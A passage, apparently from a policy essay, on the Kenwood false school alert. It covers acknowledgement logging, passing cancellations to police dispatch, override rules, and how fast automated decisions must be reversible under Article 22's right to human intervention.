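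Such a log would also help settle the Kenwood case. The public timeline does not show when the principal first opened the alert or whether the cancellation had appeared on her screen by then. According to the students, she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which suggests the system records acknowledgements. If it does, it could also have warned the safety office at 7:07 that one of the 15 recipients had not yet seen the cancellation.

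The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with software. These steps are cheap, and any one of them might have prevented the Kenwood response or made it calmer. The committee also proposes that nobody should override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That makes sense when someone is relying on a screenshot of an old alert, but it would be dangerous when a principal has seen a gun herself, so the rule should apply only to reports based on the alert.

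Some decisions must be reversible faster than others. Staff must respond to a closed gate or a false lockdown almost at once, but a shop can take a few days to review a watch list entry, provided it suspends the entry as soon as the customer complains. Article 22 gives a right to human intervention but sets no such time limits, so a shop that answers a complaint about a closed gate by letter three weeks later may have formally met its duty.
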